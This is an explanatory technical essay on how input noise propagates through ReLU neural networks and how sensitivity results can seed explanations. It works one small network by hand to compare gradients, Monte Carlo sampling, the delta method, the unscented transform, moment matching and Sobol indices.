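# How input variation spreads to a neural network's outputs, and whether it can seed explanations

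## What does it mean for variation in the inputs to reach the output?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and returns one or more numbers as output. The inputs might be the pixels of an image, the readings of a sensor or the entries on a loan application. Few of these numbers are exact. Sensors are noisy, people mistype, blood pressure differs between morning and evening, and sometimes people alter an input deliberately to get a different result. Uncertainty propagation, sensitivity analysis and robustness verification are overlapping fields that study how such variation affects the output. Engineers use their results to judge how far they can rely on a network's decision. The results also seem useful for explaining decisions, since knowing which inputs change an output is at least part of knowing why the network produced it.

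### A network small enough to compute by hand

Most networks are chains of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function g to each result. This is written z = g(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of constants; z is then the input to the next layer. A common choice for g is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without g, each output of the network would be a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, and most of the difficulties below would disappear.

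The smallest network that shows these difficulties has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

Suppose we approve an application if y is at least 1.5 and decline it otherwise. At the input (2, 1), h1 is 3 and h2 is 1, so y is 2 and we approve the application.

When the input varies, an input distribution assigns probabilities to its possible values. Suppose x2 stays at 1, while x1 is 2 on half of the forms and 0 on the other half, where applicants skipped the field and the software entered a zero. At (0, 1), h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and y is 1. The output is therefore 2 or 1 with equal probability. Its mean is 1.5, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25.

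Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their own means. Here h1 is 3 or 1, with variance 1, and h2 is 1 or 0, with variance 0.25. They rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.5. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which gives 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25, as before. Leaving out the covariance would give 1.25, five times the correct value. Moment matching replaces each layer's true distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, but some earlier forms carried only the variances forward. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) name this as the limitation of those forms in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*.

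### Why one derivative is not enough

Sensitivity is how much an output changes when an input changes. The obvious measure is the derivative, the rate of change of the output for a vanishingly small change in one input. The list of derivatives for all inputs is the gradient. Around (2, 1) both hidden units are positive, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, and the gradient is (0, 2). Lowering x1 to 0 still brings y down to 1 and turns the approval into a refusal, even though the derivative for x1 is 0 at (2, 1).

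The derivative is correct. As long as x1 is larger than x2, lowering x1 reduces h1 and h2 equally, so their effects on y cancel. Once x1 falls below 1, h2 stays at zero, so the effects no longer cancel and y drops one for one with x1. The decision flips when x1 falls below 0.5.

The behaviour is easier to see when y is written as x2 + min(x1, x2), which holds whenever x1 + x2 is not negative. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) discusses a ReLU network that computes a minimum, where the larger input always has a derivative of zero although both inputs matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. Its derivative at x = 2 is zero, even though x is the only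 input.

A derivative taken at one point measures local sensitivity. In *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) regard its dependence on that point as a deficiency and correct it by averaging over the input distribution, which gives a global measure. They find the average of the squared derivative most useful. For the worked network, suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Half of the time x1 is larger and the gradient is (0, 2); the other half, x2 is larger and the gradient is (1, 1). The averaged squares are 0.5 for x1 and 2.5 for x2, so x1 does matter over this range, though less than x2.

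Global measures can require a lot of computation. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, computed them for a diabetes classifier with eight inputs and used up to 65,536 sample points to get clearly separated results. They judged the global method impractical for VGG-16, an image classifier that they gave 3,072 colour values per picture, and changed one pixel at a time instead.

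Changing one input at a time can also miss effects, even with large steps. From (2, 1), lowering x1 to 1 leaves y at 2, and raising x2 to 2 lifts y to 4. Making both changes gives 3 at (1, 2), not the 4 predicted by adding their separate effects, because the effect of x2 depends on the value of x1. Statisticians call this an interaction. The problem grows with the number of inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, calculate that with ten inputs, one-at-a-time changes leave more than 99.75% of the input space unexplored. They accept a single derivative as sufficient for a linear model, where it is the same everywhere, but a ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so its derivative can differ from one piece to another.

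### Four different questions

People who discuss a network's sensitivity or uncertainty may be asking any of four questions, and a correct answer to one can be badly wrong for another. For example, suppose x1 is 2 or 0, as before, and x2 is 0.9 or 1.1, with all four combinations equally likely. The output is then 1.8, 2.2, 0.9 or 1.1.

How wide is the spread? The variance is 0.275. Saltelli and his co-authors call this kind of calculation uncertainty analysis.

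Learning the value of x1 would remove, on average, 0.25 of the 0.275, or about 91% of the spread. Judged by the gradient at (2, 1), x2 had all the influence, so the ranking is now reversed. This is because x1 varies a great deal under this input distribution and x2 hardly at all; the network itself is the same. Saltelli and colleagues reserve the term "sensitivity analysis" for apportioning the spread among the inputs. Of the 280 papers on sensitivity analysis that they reviewed, mostly highly cited ones from a wide range of fields, 24 measured the spread without apportioning it.

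The worst case is the furthest the output can move, which here means a fall to 0.9. Unlike the average case, it doesn't depend on probabilities. Suppose x2 is fixed at 1 again and only one form in a hundred has the skipped field. The mean of y is then 1.99 and its variance is just under 0.01, but the worst case is still a refusal at y = 1. A person who tampers with inputs will look for that one harmful value, while random noise lands on it only by chance. Worst-case methods therefore consider every input in a perturbation region, usually all those within a stated distance of the original. Some of these methods produce a certificate, which is a proof that the decision stays the same throughout the region.

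"Worst case" also has a weaker sense. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) defines sensitivity over a data set as the largest variation in the output relative to the size of small perturbations. This maximum is computed from derivatives, so at the single point (2, 1) it would still be zero for x1.

We can't tell from the numbers so far why the model is uncertain about this decision. The example network's weights are fixed, so it always returns the same y for the same input, and the spread of y reflects only the variation in the inputs.

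### Input variation and the model's own uncertainty

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If two applicants both have the inputs (2, 1), but one repays the loan and the other defaults, no function of those inputs can predict both outcomes correctly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Suppose that in every training example both inputs were positive and x1 was larger. The rule y = 2·x2 would fit those examples as well as the worked network does, but at (0, 1) the rule gives 2, an approval, and the network gives 1, a refusal.

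A wrong entry for x1 is a different problem from either. Even if the true value fully predicts the outcome and the network has learned the right function, the decision can be wrong because the number on the form was wrong. *DnNP* (2026), which presents a method for learning from noisy inputs, uses separate terms for uncertainty about the function, noise in the output and measurement noise in the inputs.

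Papers differ on whether to separate input uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) uses "input uncertainty" as another name for aleatoric uncertainty. *Unified Uncertainties* (Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich, 2024) gives it its own term, but argues that it starts as aleatoric uncertainty and becomes epistemic as it passes through the network.

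In the 2024 experiments, the researchers added increasing noise to the inputs of a toy classification task and carried it to the output with a derivative-based formula. The estimate of input uncertainty barely moved, while the estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose. Someone who trusted those figures might collect more training data when the problem was a noisy sensor. Estimates from repeated sampling of the noisy inputs did reflect the increase in noise. In the 2025 work, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich gave the network the noise level as an additional input. On the same toy task, the uncertainty reported by three of the five methods hardly changed as the noise grew. Ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) and Flipout (which learns a distribution over the weights) did respond, though the researchers credit both in the abstract and only ensembles in the list of contributions. These experiments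 are small, and the earlier ones used only toy data, so they show that the two kinds of uncertainty can be confused but not how often this happens.

Many texts add to these definitions that more data can remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that one standard reference defines aleatoric uncertainty by randomness and epistemic uncertainty by lack of knowledge, then also calls the first irreducible and the second reducible. The added claim does not hold up well, because measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. A coin toss is the textbook case of pure chance, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the division makes sense only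 within a stated model, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) agrees.

More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. More examples in which x1 is the larger will never decide between the two rules that fit the training examples equally well, but a single noise-free observation at (0, 1) will. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point with a similar construction, in which all the uncertainty is epistemic by the field's standard measure, yet no amount of data from the training distribution reduces it. The meaning of "more" epistemic uncertainty is also in dispute. *Position* (2025) observes that if only two candidate models remain and they contradict each other, the uncertainty is large under a definition based on disagreement but near zero under one based on the number of surviving candidates. Definitions by source (noise in the data,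 gaps in what the model has learned) withstand these objections better, provided one specifies the model and inputs.

### Attribution, explanation and faithfulness

A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues define the contributions relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Uncertainty attribution scores how much each input contributed to the uncertainty of a prediction.

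The point (0, 0) is a natural baseline for the worked network because y is 0 there, which leaves 2 units of output to divide between x1 and x2. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each input's average by its change from the baseline. Past the baseline, x1 is larger than x2 everywhere on this line and the gradient is (0, 2), so x1 receives 0 and x2 receives 2. An older method, named after Lloyd Shapley, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect on y. If x1 goes first, y stays at 0 and x2 then adds 2. If x2 goes first, it adds 1 and x1 then adds another 1. The averages are 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2.

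Both lists add up to 2, and both follow correctly from their definitions. Sundararajan and his co-authors find the same split for a plain minimum and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

An explanation is any account, in numbers, words or pictures, from which a person can understand why the network gave its output. It is faithful if it reflects how the model actually computes that output. At (2, 1), the statement "small changes to x1 make no difference here" is faithful, but "x1 played no part in the approval" is not, even though both are based on the same zero and a reader would find them equally believable. Faithfulness is hard to test. One common test alters the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the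 training data.

### Three ways to seed an explanation

A sensitivity result seeds an explanation when the explanation starts from it. The result can set the order of a search. For example, a program looking for the inputs that must stay fixed to guarantee the approval would try releasing x1 before x2, because x1 has the smaller derivative. The result can also determine what a text must mention. A program that finds that x1 accounts for 91% of the variance might write that the outcome is uncertain "mainly because x1 is often missing". Or the result can itself be the explanation. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) proposes using the derivatives at one observation as the reasons for one output, and squared derivatives averaged over the training data as a summary of what the model has learned.

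The harm a misleading sensitivity does depends on which of these ways it is used. A search that checks every step will detect that the approval can be lost if x1 ranges down to 0, so a bad starting order only wastes some computing time. A text generator that works from the gradient at (2, 1) will leave x1 out, and the omission will remain unless someone has built in a separate check. If the derivative is itself the explanation, the reader gets the zero uncorrected.

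## How is the spread of the output computed from the spread of the inputs?

Suppose the two inputs of the worked network are noisy measurements. The first has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 (the square root of the variance), the second has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and their errors are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped). At the mean input, (2, 1), the network returns y = 2 and we approve the application. With the noise, y has a mean of about 1.89 and a variance of about 0.91, and we refuse about 34% of the time. We can calculate these figures exactly because the network has only one hidden layer. Deeper networks need approximations, and the common ones give different results even on this small example.

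The spread is easy to compute for a network's weighted sums. The matrix Σ holds the inputs' variances on its diagonal and their covariances in the other cells. If the inputs have mean μ, then Wx + b has mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Both formulas hold for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. In the worked network, x1 + x2 has mean 3 and x1 − x2 has mean 1. Each has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and their covariance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The spread is harder to compute after these two sums pass through ReLU.

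### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling avoids the problem by running the network on many random inputs. Each run draws a pair (x1, x2) from the input distribution and records the output y. The mean and variance of the recorded values estimate the mean and variance of y, and the share below 1.5 estimates the probability of a refusal. The procedure works for any architecture and any kind of noise. For example, if x1 is either 2 or 0 because some applicants skipped a field, only the way the pairs are drawn changes.

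An accurate estimate takes many runs. The typical error in the estimated mean is the standard deviation of y divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here the standard deviation is about 0.96, so 100 runs give an error of about 0.1 and 10,000 runs give an error of about 0.01. With 100 runs, it would be hard to tell a mean of 1.89 from a mean of 2.

The formula for Monte Carlo error in a single output contains the output's variance and the number of samples, but not the number of inputs. This seems to conflict with the claim in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) that the computation Monte Carlo needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) makes the narrower and more plausible criticism that the estimated covariances get worse for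 high-dimensional data such as images.

### The delta method

The delta method replaces the network with its tangent at the mean input. Let J be the matrix of derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. The output's mean is approximately the network's value at the mean input, and its covariance is approximately JΣJᵀ. The example network has a single output, so J is the gradient, (0, 2), and the variance is 0² × 1 + 2² × 0.25 = 1. A Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1 falls below 1.5 about 31% of the time.

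These values are close to the correct ones partly because two errors happen to offset each other. The delta method uses a slope of 2 for x2 everywhere, although the slope is only 1 where x1 is the smaller input, and this inflates the computed variance. It also leaves out x1, which reduces the computed variance.

If the standard deviation of the noise in x1 is 3 instead of 1, the delta method still gives mean 2 and variance 1, because it multiplies the extra noise by a derivative of zero. The correct mean is about 1.48 and the correct variance about 1.26, so we would refuse about half of the applications instead of 31%.

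The delta method's error has no upper limit. Kuang and Lin give the example of a network that computes sin(x), where x is Gaussian with mean 0. The delta method estimates the output variance as the variance of x, however large that is. But sin(x) stays between −1 and 1, so its true variance is bounded, and it approaches 1/2 as the variance of x grows.

For a ReLU network, the method is exact as long as the noise never moves a hidden unit past the point where ReLU changes slope. If each input of the example network stayed within 0.5 of its mean, x1 could never fall below x2, so the output would always be 2·x2 and its variance would be four times that of x2.

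The method also takes little compute. Petersen and colleagues estimate that computing J takes roughly as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. A network with thousands of inputs and one output therefore needs about one extra evaluation.

### The unscented transform

Engineers developed the unscented transform for Kalman filters, which track a moving system from noisy measurements. It replaces the input distribution with a few chosen points, called sigma points, that have the same mean and covariance. With n inputs there are 2n + 1 sigma points, made up of the mean and two more points for each input, one on each side of the mean. The method runs the network at every point and takes the weighted mean and variance of the results, so it needs no derivatives.

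In the simplest setting for two inputs, the central point has weight zero and the other four have weight 1/4 each. They lie √2 standard deviations from the mean:

| x1 | x2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.41 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.59 | 1 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The mean of y over these points is 1.90 and its variance is 1.03. The mean is much more accurate than the delta method's, because the second point lies beyond the kink and so the estimate includes the effect of x1. The variance is slightly less accurate than the delta method's.

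The result depends heavily on how the points are spaced. Kuang and Lin distinguish this older form from a 2002 version, now the usual one in filtering research, whose default settings place the points very close to the mean. With the settings they tested, the distance here would be 0.0014 standard deviations. All the points would then lie on the same linear piece of the worked network, so the result would again be mean 2 and variance 1.

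A wider spacing can also fail. Kuang and Lin give the example of a network that computes sin(πx/α) from a single input x, with sigma points at −α, 0 and α. The sine is zero at all three points, so the transform gives a variance of zero even though the output varies. Any method that evaluates the network at only a few fixed points can miss variation between them.

### The mean and variance of one ReLU

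Moment matching calculates, layer by layer, what ReLU does to a Gaussian. Let the input to a hidden unit be a = μ + σu, where u is a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). Let φ(u) be the height of its bell curve at u and Φ(t) the probability that u is below t. The ratio t = μ/σ is how many standard deviations the unit's mean input lies above ReLU's kink at 0.

The unit is active when u is greater than −t, which has probability Φ(t). Only these values contribute to the mean of the output, so

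E[ReLU(a)] = ∫ (μ + σu) φ(u) du, taken from −t to infinity, = μΦ(t) + σφ(t).

The first term is μ times the probability of being active. The second follows because uφ(u) is the derivative of −φ(u), so its integral from −t to infinity is φ(t). Squaring the output before averaging, and integrating by parts once, gives

E[ReLU(a)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(t) + μσφ(t).

Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance. Brach, Sick and Dürr (2020), in *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation*, give both formulas and, like Wright and colleagues, trace them to a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton. That paper also contains an early version of the layer-by-layer procedure.

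For h1, t is 3/√1.25 = 2.68. The unit is active 99.6% of the time, so ReLU barely changes the mean (from 3 to 3.001) or the variance (from 1.25 to 1.242). For h2, t is 0.89 and the unit is inactive 19% of the time. Replacing its negative values with zero raises the mean from 1 to 1.113 and reduces the variance from 1.25 to 0.892.

The mean of y is therefore 3.001 − 1.113 = 1.888. Almost all of the drop from 2 comes from h2, which enters y with a minus sign. The noise is symmetric but lowers the output on average, because a low x1 reduces y and a high x1 doesn't raise it.

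### Why the covariances are hard

Computing the variance of y also requires the covariance between h1 and h2, as it did when applicants skipped a field. Leaving it out here gives a variance of 2.13, more than twice the correct value. A Gaussian with that variance and the correct mean would give a 40% probability of refusal.

To find the covariance we need the average of h1 × h2, which is an integral over the region where both sums are positive, weighted by a two-dimensional bell curve that the correlation stretches along a diagonal. The result depends on five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance), which Kuang and Lin consider too many for a lookup table. A layer of 400 neurons also has 79,800 pairs to compute. Earlier researchers who kept the covariances mostly used approximations or handled only special cases, such as neurons with a mean input of zero.

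Wright and colleagues found a general series for it. Let ρ be the correlation between the two inputs to ReLU, which here is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The covariance of the outputs is a sum of terms for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each equal to

(ρᵏ / k!) × (σ1ᵏ × kth derivative of E[h1] by μ1) × (σ2ᵏ × kth derivative of E[h2] by μ2).

For ReLU the first derivative of the mean is Φ(t), the probability that the unit is active, so the first term is the covariance of the two sums multiplied by both units' probabilities. In the worked network this term is about 0.609, and the later terms together add less than 0.001. The full calculation is 1.2417 + 0.8918 − 2 × 0.6095 = 0.9145, which rounds to the 0.91 given at the start.

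The series converges quickly in harder cases as well. Wright and colleagues compared it with numerical integration for pairs of neurons with correlation 0.5 and mean inputs between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. An approximation that Wu and colleagues published in 2019 was off by as much as 0.116.

Kuang and Lin replace the series with closed formulas for ReLU and four other activation functions, and extend them to residual layers, which add a linear function of their input to the activation's output. They call their formulas exact and object that the series must be cut off at some point. In practice the two approaches differ less than this suggests, because the formulas for ReLU and several of the other functions contain the bivariate normal probability (the chance that two correlated Gaussians both fall below given values), which their program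 evaluates by numerical integration. They also cite a 1990 paper by Bengt Muthén on censored Gaussian variables as another way to derive the ReLU mean and covariance, so the mathematics for ReLU, at least, is older than one would think from the neural network literature.

With the covariance in hand, we can compare the methods on the same example. The last column treats each approximate output as a Gaussian.

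| Method | Mean of y | Variance of y | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.89 | 0.91 | 34% |
| Delta method | 2 | 1 | 31% |
| Unscented transform, wide spacing | 1.90 | 1.03 | 35% |
| Moment matching | 1.89 | 0.91 | 34% |
| Moment matching without covariances | 1.89 | 2.13 | 40% |

Leaving out the covariances can also make the computed variance too small. Kuang and Lin consider m neurons that all copy the same input and an output that averages them. The output equals the input, so it has the same variance, but a method that treats the neurons as independent divides that variance by m. Petersen and colleagues describe a similar loss of spread from layer to layer. Whether the computed variance is too large or too small depends on the weights. It is too large in the worked network, which subtracts two neurons that rise together, and too small in the averaging network, which adds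 such neurons.

The shortcut does little harm in some settings. Brach and colleagues applied it to MC dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons at prediction time and uses the variation in the answers to estimate the model's own uncertainty. They argue that the random switching keeps correlations small in deeper layers. On nine regression data sets, their method took 0.04 or 0.05 seconds, compared with 2 to 31 seconds for 10,000 sampling runs. The prediction errors were about the same, but the predicted distribution was clearly worse on a naval propulsion data set. There is much less reason to expect small covariances when the noise is in the inputs, because noise in an input reaches every neuron that uses it, whereas dropout gives each neuron its own source of randomness.

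### What changes with depth

The calculation for the worked network is exact because a sum of Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian, so each ReLU receives the Gaussian input that the formula requires. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives closed formulas for all networks like this one, with one hidden layer of ReLUs and Gaussian inputs, excluding corner cases such as an input with no noise or two perfectly correlated neurons.

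With a second hidden layer, the assumption of Gaussian inputs no longer holds. The output h2 is exactly zero 19% of the time and never negative, so it isn't Gaussian. Moment matching still replaces the actual distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, then repeats the calculation. Wright and colleagues repeat a loose justification from earlier work, that a neuron in a wide network sums many inputs and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. They list a theory of when the approximation holds among the open problems. Cumulant propagation also carries statistics beyond the mean and covariance.

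Kuang and Lin give a counterexample to their own method that shows how badly the assumption can fail. The first layer returns 2 if x is positive and 0 otherwise, each with probability 1/2. The second returns a large number α if the first layer's output is greater than 3, and 0 otherwise. The first layer never returns more than 2, so the true output is always 0. Moment matching replaces the values 0 and 2 with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which is greater than 3 about 2% of the time. The predicted output therefore has a positive mean and variance, and both grow without limit as α increases.

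No efficient method is likely to be exact for every deep network. Kuang and Lin describe computing the output distribution as NP-hard and computing its moments as #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For example, a ReLU network can be built to return 1 when a formula is true and 0 when it is false. If fair coin flips set the variables, the network's mean output is the fraction of all combinations that make the formula true. Multiplying that mean by the number of combinations gives the number of solutions, and nobody knows a fast way to count those for formulas in general.

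The prospects are better for small noise. Kuang and Lin divide the input noise by a number λ and ask how fast the error falls as λ grows. They define the error as the largest difference, across smooth test functions, between a function's average under the true output distribution and its average under the approximate one. The error shrinks at least as fast as 1/λ⁴ for moment matching, but generally only as 1/λ² for the delta method. Halving the noise would divide the first error by about 16 and the second by about 4.

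The difference between the delta method and moment matching comes mainly from the mean. Where a network curves, symmetric noise shifts the average output by an amount proportional to the noise variance. Moment matching includes this shift, which the delta method misses. The same rate holds through any fixed number of layers, although each layer can multiply the error by a constant that depends on its weights. In a deep network with large weights, the guarantee may therefore be of little use for any particular amount of noise.

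The proof assumes an activation function with four bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. This exclusion matters most near ReLU's kink at 0. When the input has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the output has mean 0.4σ but the delta method gives 0, so halving σ only halves the error.

### Measured accuracy

Wright and colleagues tested their method on random networks with four and eight layers, using 75,000 Monte Carlo samples as the reference. On average, the sampled variance was 0.7% to 1.6% higher than the calculated variance. For an older method, which approximates the network by a simpler function, the gap was 7% to 22%. On a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the new method was within 1% on average for every output, while the older one was off by 38% to 73%. Wright and colleagues had worried that training might create correlations that random weights lack, but training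 did not make the method less accurate on this network.

Kuang and Lin tested the approximation under harder conditions. Their 36 random networks had either 5 hidden layers of 400 neurons or 20 of 100, and they tested each one with input noise variances of 0.01, 1 and 100. They measured each method's error by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. At the highest noise level, the median ratio of each method's error to that of moment matching was about 33 for the older unscented transform, 340 for the delta method and 2,000 for the 2002 unscented transform. Even at the lowest level, moment matching was more accurate than the delta method in all 32 cases where the delta method gave a finite result.

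The KL divergence used a Gaussian with the true mean and variance as its reference, so it doesn't measure any difference in shape between the real output distribution and a Gaussian, which was measured separately. All the networks had three inputs and one output, and the trained ones had learned only ten random data points. The method doesn't yet cover softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, so it leaves out the attention layers of language models.

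In a separate test, Kuang and Lin trained small Bayesian networks, whose weights are random, on eleven regression data sets. In the two cases they highlight, Wright and colleagues' series became more accurate with each added term, and the closed formulas were even more accurate. More accurate propagation does not always produce a better model. When Wright and colleagues used their series to train such networks, the improvement was modest, and performance fell on some data sets. Kuang and Lin suggest that a flexible model can learn to compensate for a wrong formula.

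### The case for linearization

Two papers are much more favourable to the delta method. Petersen and colleagues prove that linearization gives the best possible Gaussian approximation for a single ReLU when error is measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their rule leaves the Gaussian unchanged if its mean is positive and otherwise replaces it with the constant zero.

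The proof is easy to follow on h2, whose true distribution puts 19% of the probability at exactly zero and follows the original Gaussian above zero. A Gaussian with nonzero spread can't put probability on a single point, so its total variation error must be at least 19%. The original Gaussian has exactly that error. A moment-matched Gaussian has the correct mean and variance, but its density differs from the true one almost everywhere above zero, so its error is larger.

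This does not contradict the results of Kuang and Lin, who scored means and variances. The optimality proof also covers only one neuron at a time. When Petersen and colleagues combine the layers, their rule for Gaussian noise reduces to JΣJᵀ, which gave a less accurate chance of refusal than moment matching on the worked network. In their test on networks with four ReLU layers that classify irises, linearization did slightly better than an approximate form of moment matching, with less computation. The test did not include the exact covariance formulas.

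Linearization always centres the calculated distribution on the network's ordinary output, whereas moment matching shifts it. They count this as an advantage of linearization, but if the inputs really are noisy, the average output does shift, and the average of y is 1.89 rather than 2. Their strongest case is probably Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite mean or variance for moment matching to use. Linearization still works, by multiplying the width of each input's noise by the absolute value of the derivative with respect to that input and adding the results.

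Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, linearize networks with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor (here 0.01) instead of setting them to zero. The linearized network's output is a weighted sum of the input errors, so its whole distribution can be computed, not just its variance. For example, if the errors are independent and uniform between −β and β, the output variance is β²/3 times the sum of the squared derivatives.

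They report excellent agreement with Monte Carlo even for large perturbations, and attribute it to errors in individual neurons tending to cancel as they pass through a deep network. Their test case was a network that represents one particular mathematical operator. Whether the errors cancel in another network depends on its weights. They don't cancel in the worked network, where linearization gets the mean of h1 wrong by 0.001 and that of h2 by 0.113, so nearly all of the second error reaches the output. A wide network has more neurons whose errors could offset each other, but the sine example shows that this isn't guaranteed.

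### Choosing a method

The delta method is the natural first choice when the network has few outputs and the noise is small enough that it rarely pushes a hidden unit's input across the kink. The ratio t from the ReLU formula, which is the mean of that input divided by its standard deviation, shows how likely a crossing is. If t is above 3 or below −3 for every unit, each one stays on its side of the kink more than 99.8% of the time and linearization loses very little accuracy. In the worked network the values are 2.68 and 0.89, and the second is low enough that linearization may be inaccurate. A large network will nearly always have some units with t close to zero, so the ratios are only a guide, and a few hundred sampling runs are a better test.

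The unscented transform suits programs that can run a network but have no access to its derivatives. It is practical only with a modest number of inputs, because it takes 17 runs for the eight-input diabetes classifier mentioned earlier but 6,145 for VGG-16, whose inputs are 3,072 colour values. It is also worth checking the spacing of the points, since the default may simply reproduce the delta method.

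With larger Gaussian noise and one hidden layer, moment matching with the full covariance is the clear choice because its mean and variance are exact. It remains a good approximation in many deeper networks, though it needs an occasional check against sampling. The main obstacle is width. For layers of n neurons, one run of the network takes about n² operations per layer and carrying the covariance takes about n³, so the calculation takes roughly as much computation as n runs. Dropping the covariances avoids this extra computation, but for input noise it risks errors like the 2.13 above.

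Monte Carlo sampling is more competitive with moment matching than it looks from the published timings. On a wide network, Kuang and Lin measured 88 milliseconds for moment matching and 1.79 seconds for sampling with 65,536 samples. If the time is proportional to the number of samples, about 3,000 samples would have taken as long as moment matching and estimated the mean to within about 2% of the output's standard deviation, which is accurate enough for many purposes. Sampling also handles noise of any shape and any type of layer, including softmax, and its accuracy doesn't depend on depth.

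The analytic methods have a clearer advantage when the calculation must run thousands of times, for example during training, or when random error would cause problems. Very rare events are difficult for all the methods, including sampling. To estimate a one-in-a-million chance, sampling needs many millions of runs, and a fitted Gaussian is least reliable that far from the mean, so a method that guarantees bounds on the probability is safer.

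## Which inputs account for the spread?

The variance of 0.91 measures how far the noise moves the example network's output, but it doesn't show which of the two measurements to improve. To decide that, we have to divide the variance between x1 and x2. This is easy when the output is a weighted sum of independent inputs, because each input contributes its variance times its squared weight. In most other functions, the effect of one input depends on another, so part of the variance cannot be assigned to either input alone.

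### Main effects and interactions

Suppose x1 is 0 or 2 and x2 is 0.5 or 1.5, independently and with equal probability. The four possible outputs have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.875. The Sobol-Hoeffding decomposition, which takes its name from the mathematicians Ilya Sobol and Wassily Hoeffding, writes the output as a sum:

y = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

Here f0 is the mean output. The main effect f1(x1) is the average of y for a given x1, minus f0. When x1 is 0, for example, the outputs 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, which is 0.5 below the mean. The main effect f2(x2) is defined the same way, and the interaction f12 is what remains of y after subtracting f0, f1 and f2.

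| x1 | x2 | y | f1 | f2 | f12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Because the inputs are independent, the three effects are uncorrelated and their variances add up to 0.25 + 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.875. With d inputs there is one such term for every nonempty group of inputs, or 2ᵈ − 1 terms, which is already 255 for the eight-input diabetes classifier.

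A Sobol index is the variance of one of these terms divided by the total variance. The first-order index of x1 is 0.25/0.875 = 0.286, the fraction of the variance that we would remove, on average, by learning x1. The 91% calculated earlier for x1 was also a first-order index. The index of x2 is 0.643, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.071. x2 now has the larger index because its two values are 1 apart instead of 0.2.

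The total index of an input is the sum of all the terms that involve it, which is 0.286 + 0.071 = 0.357 for x1 and 0.714 for x2. It is also the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew all the other inputs. The first-order index therefore helps us decide which input to measure better, while the total index helps us decide which inputs to ignore. Kucherenko and Iooss describe the usual practice of fixing inputs with a low total index at a standard value to simplify a model. A low first-order index wouldn't justify this. For example, if y = x1·x2 and each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, both first-order indices are 0 but both total indices are 1.

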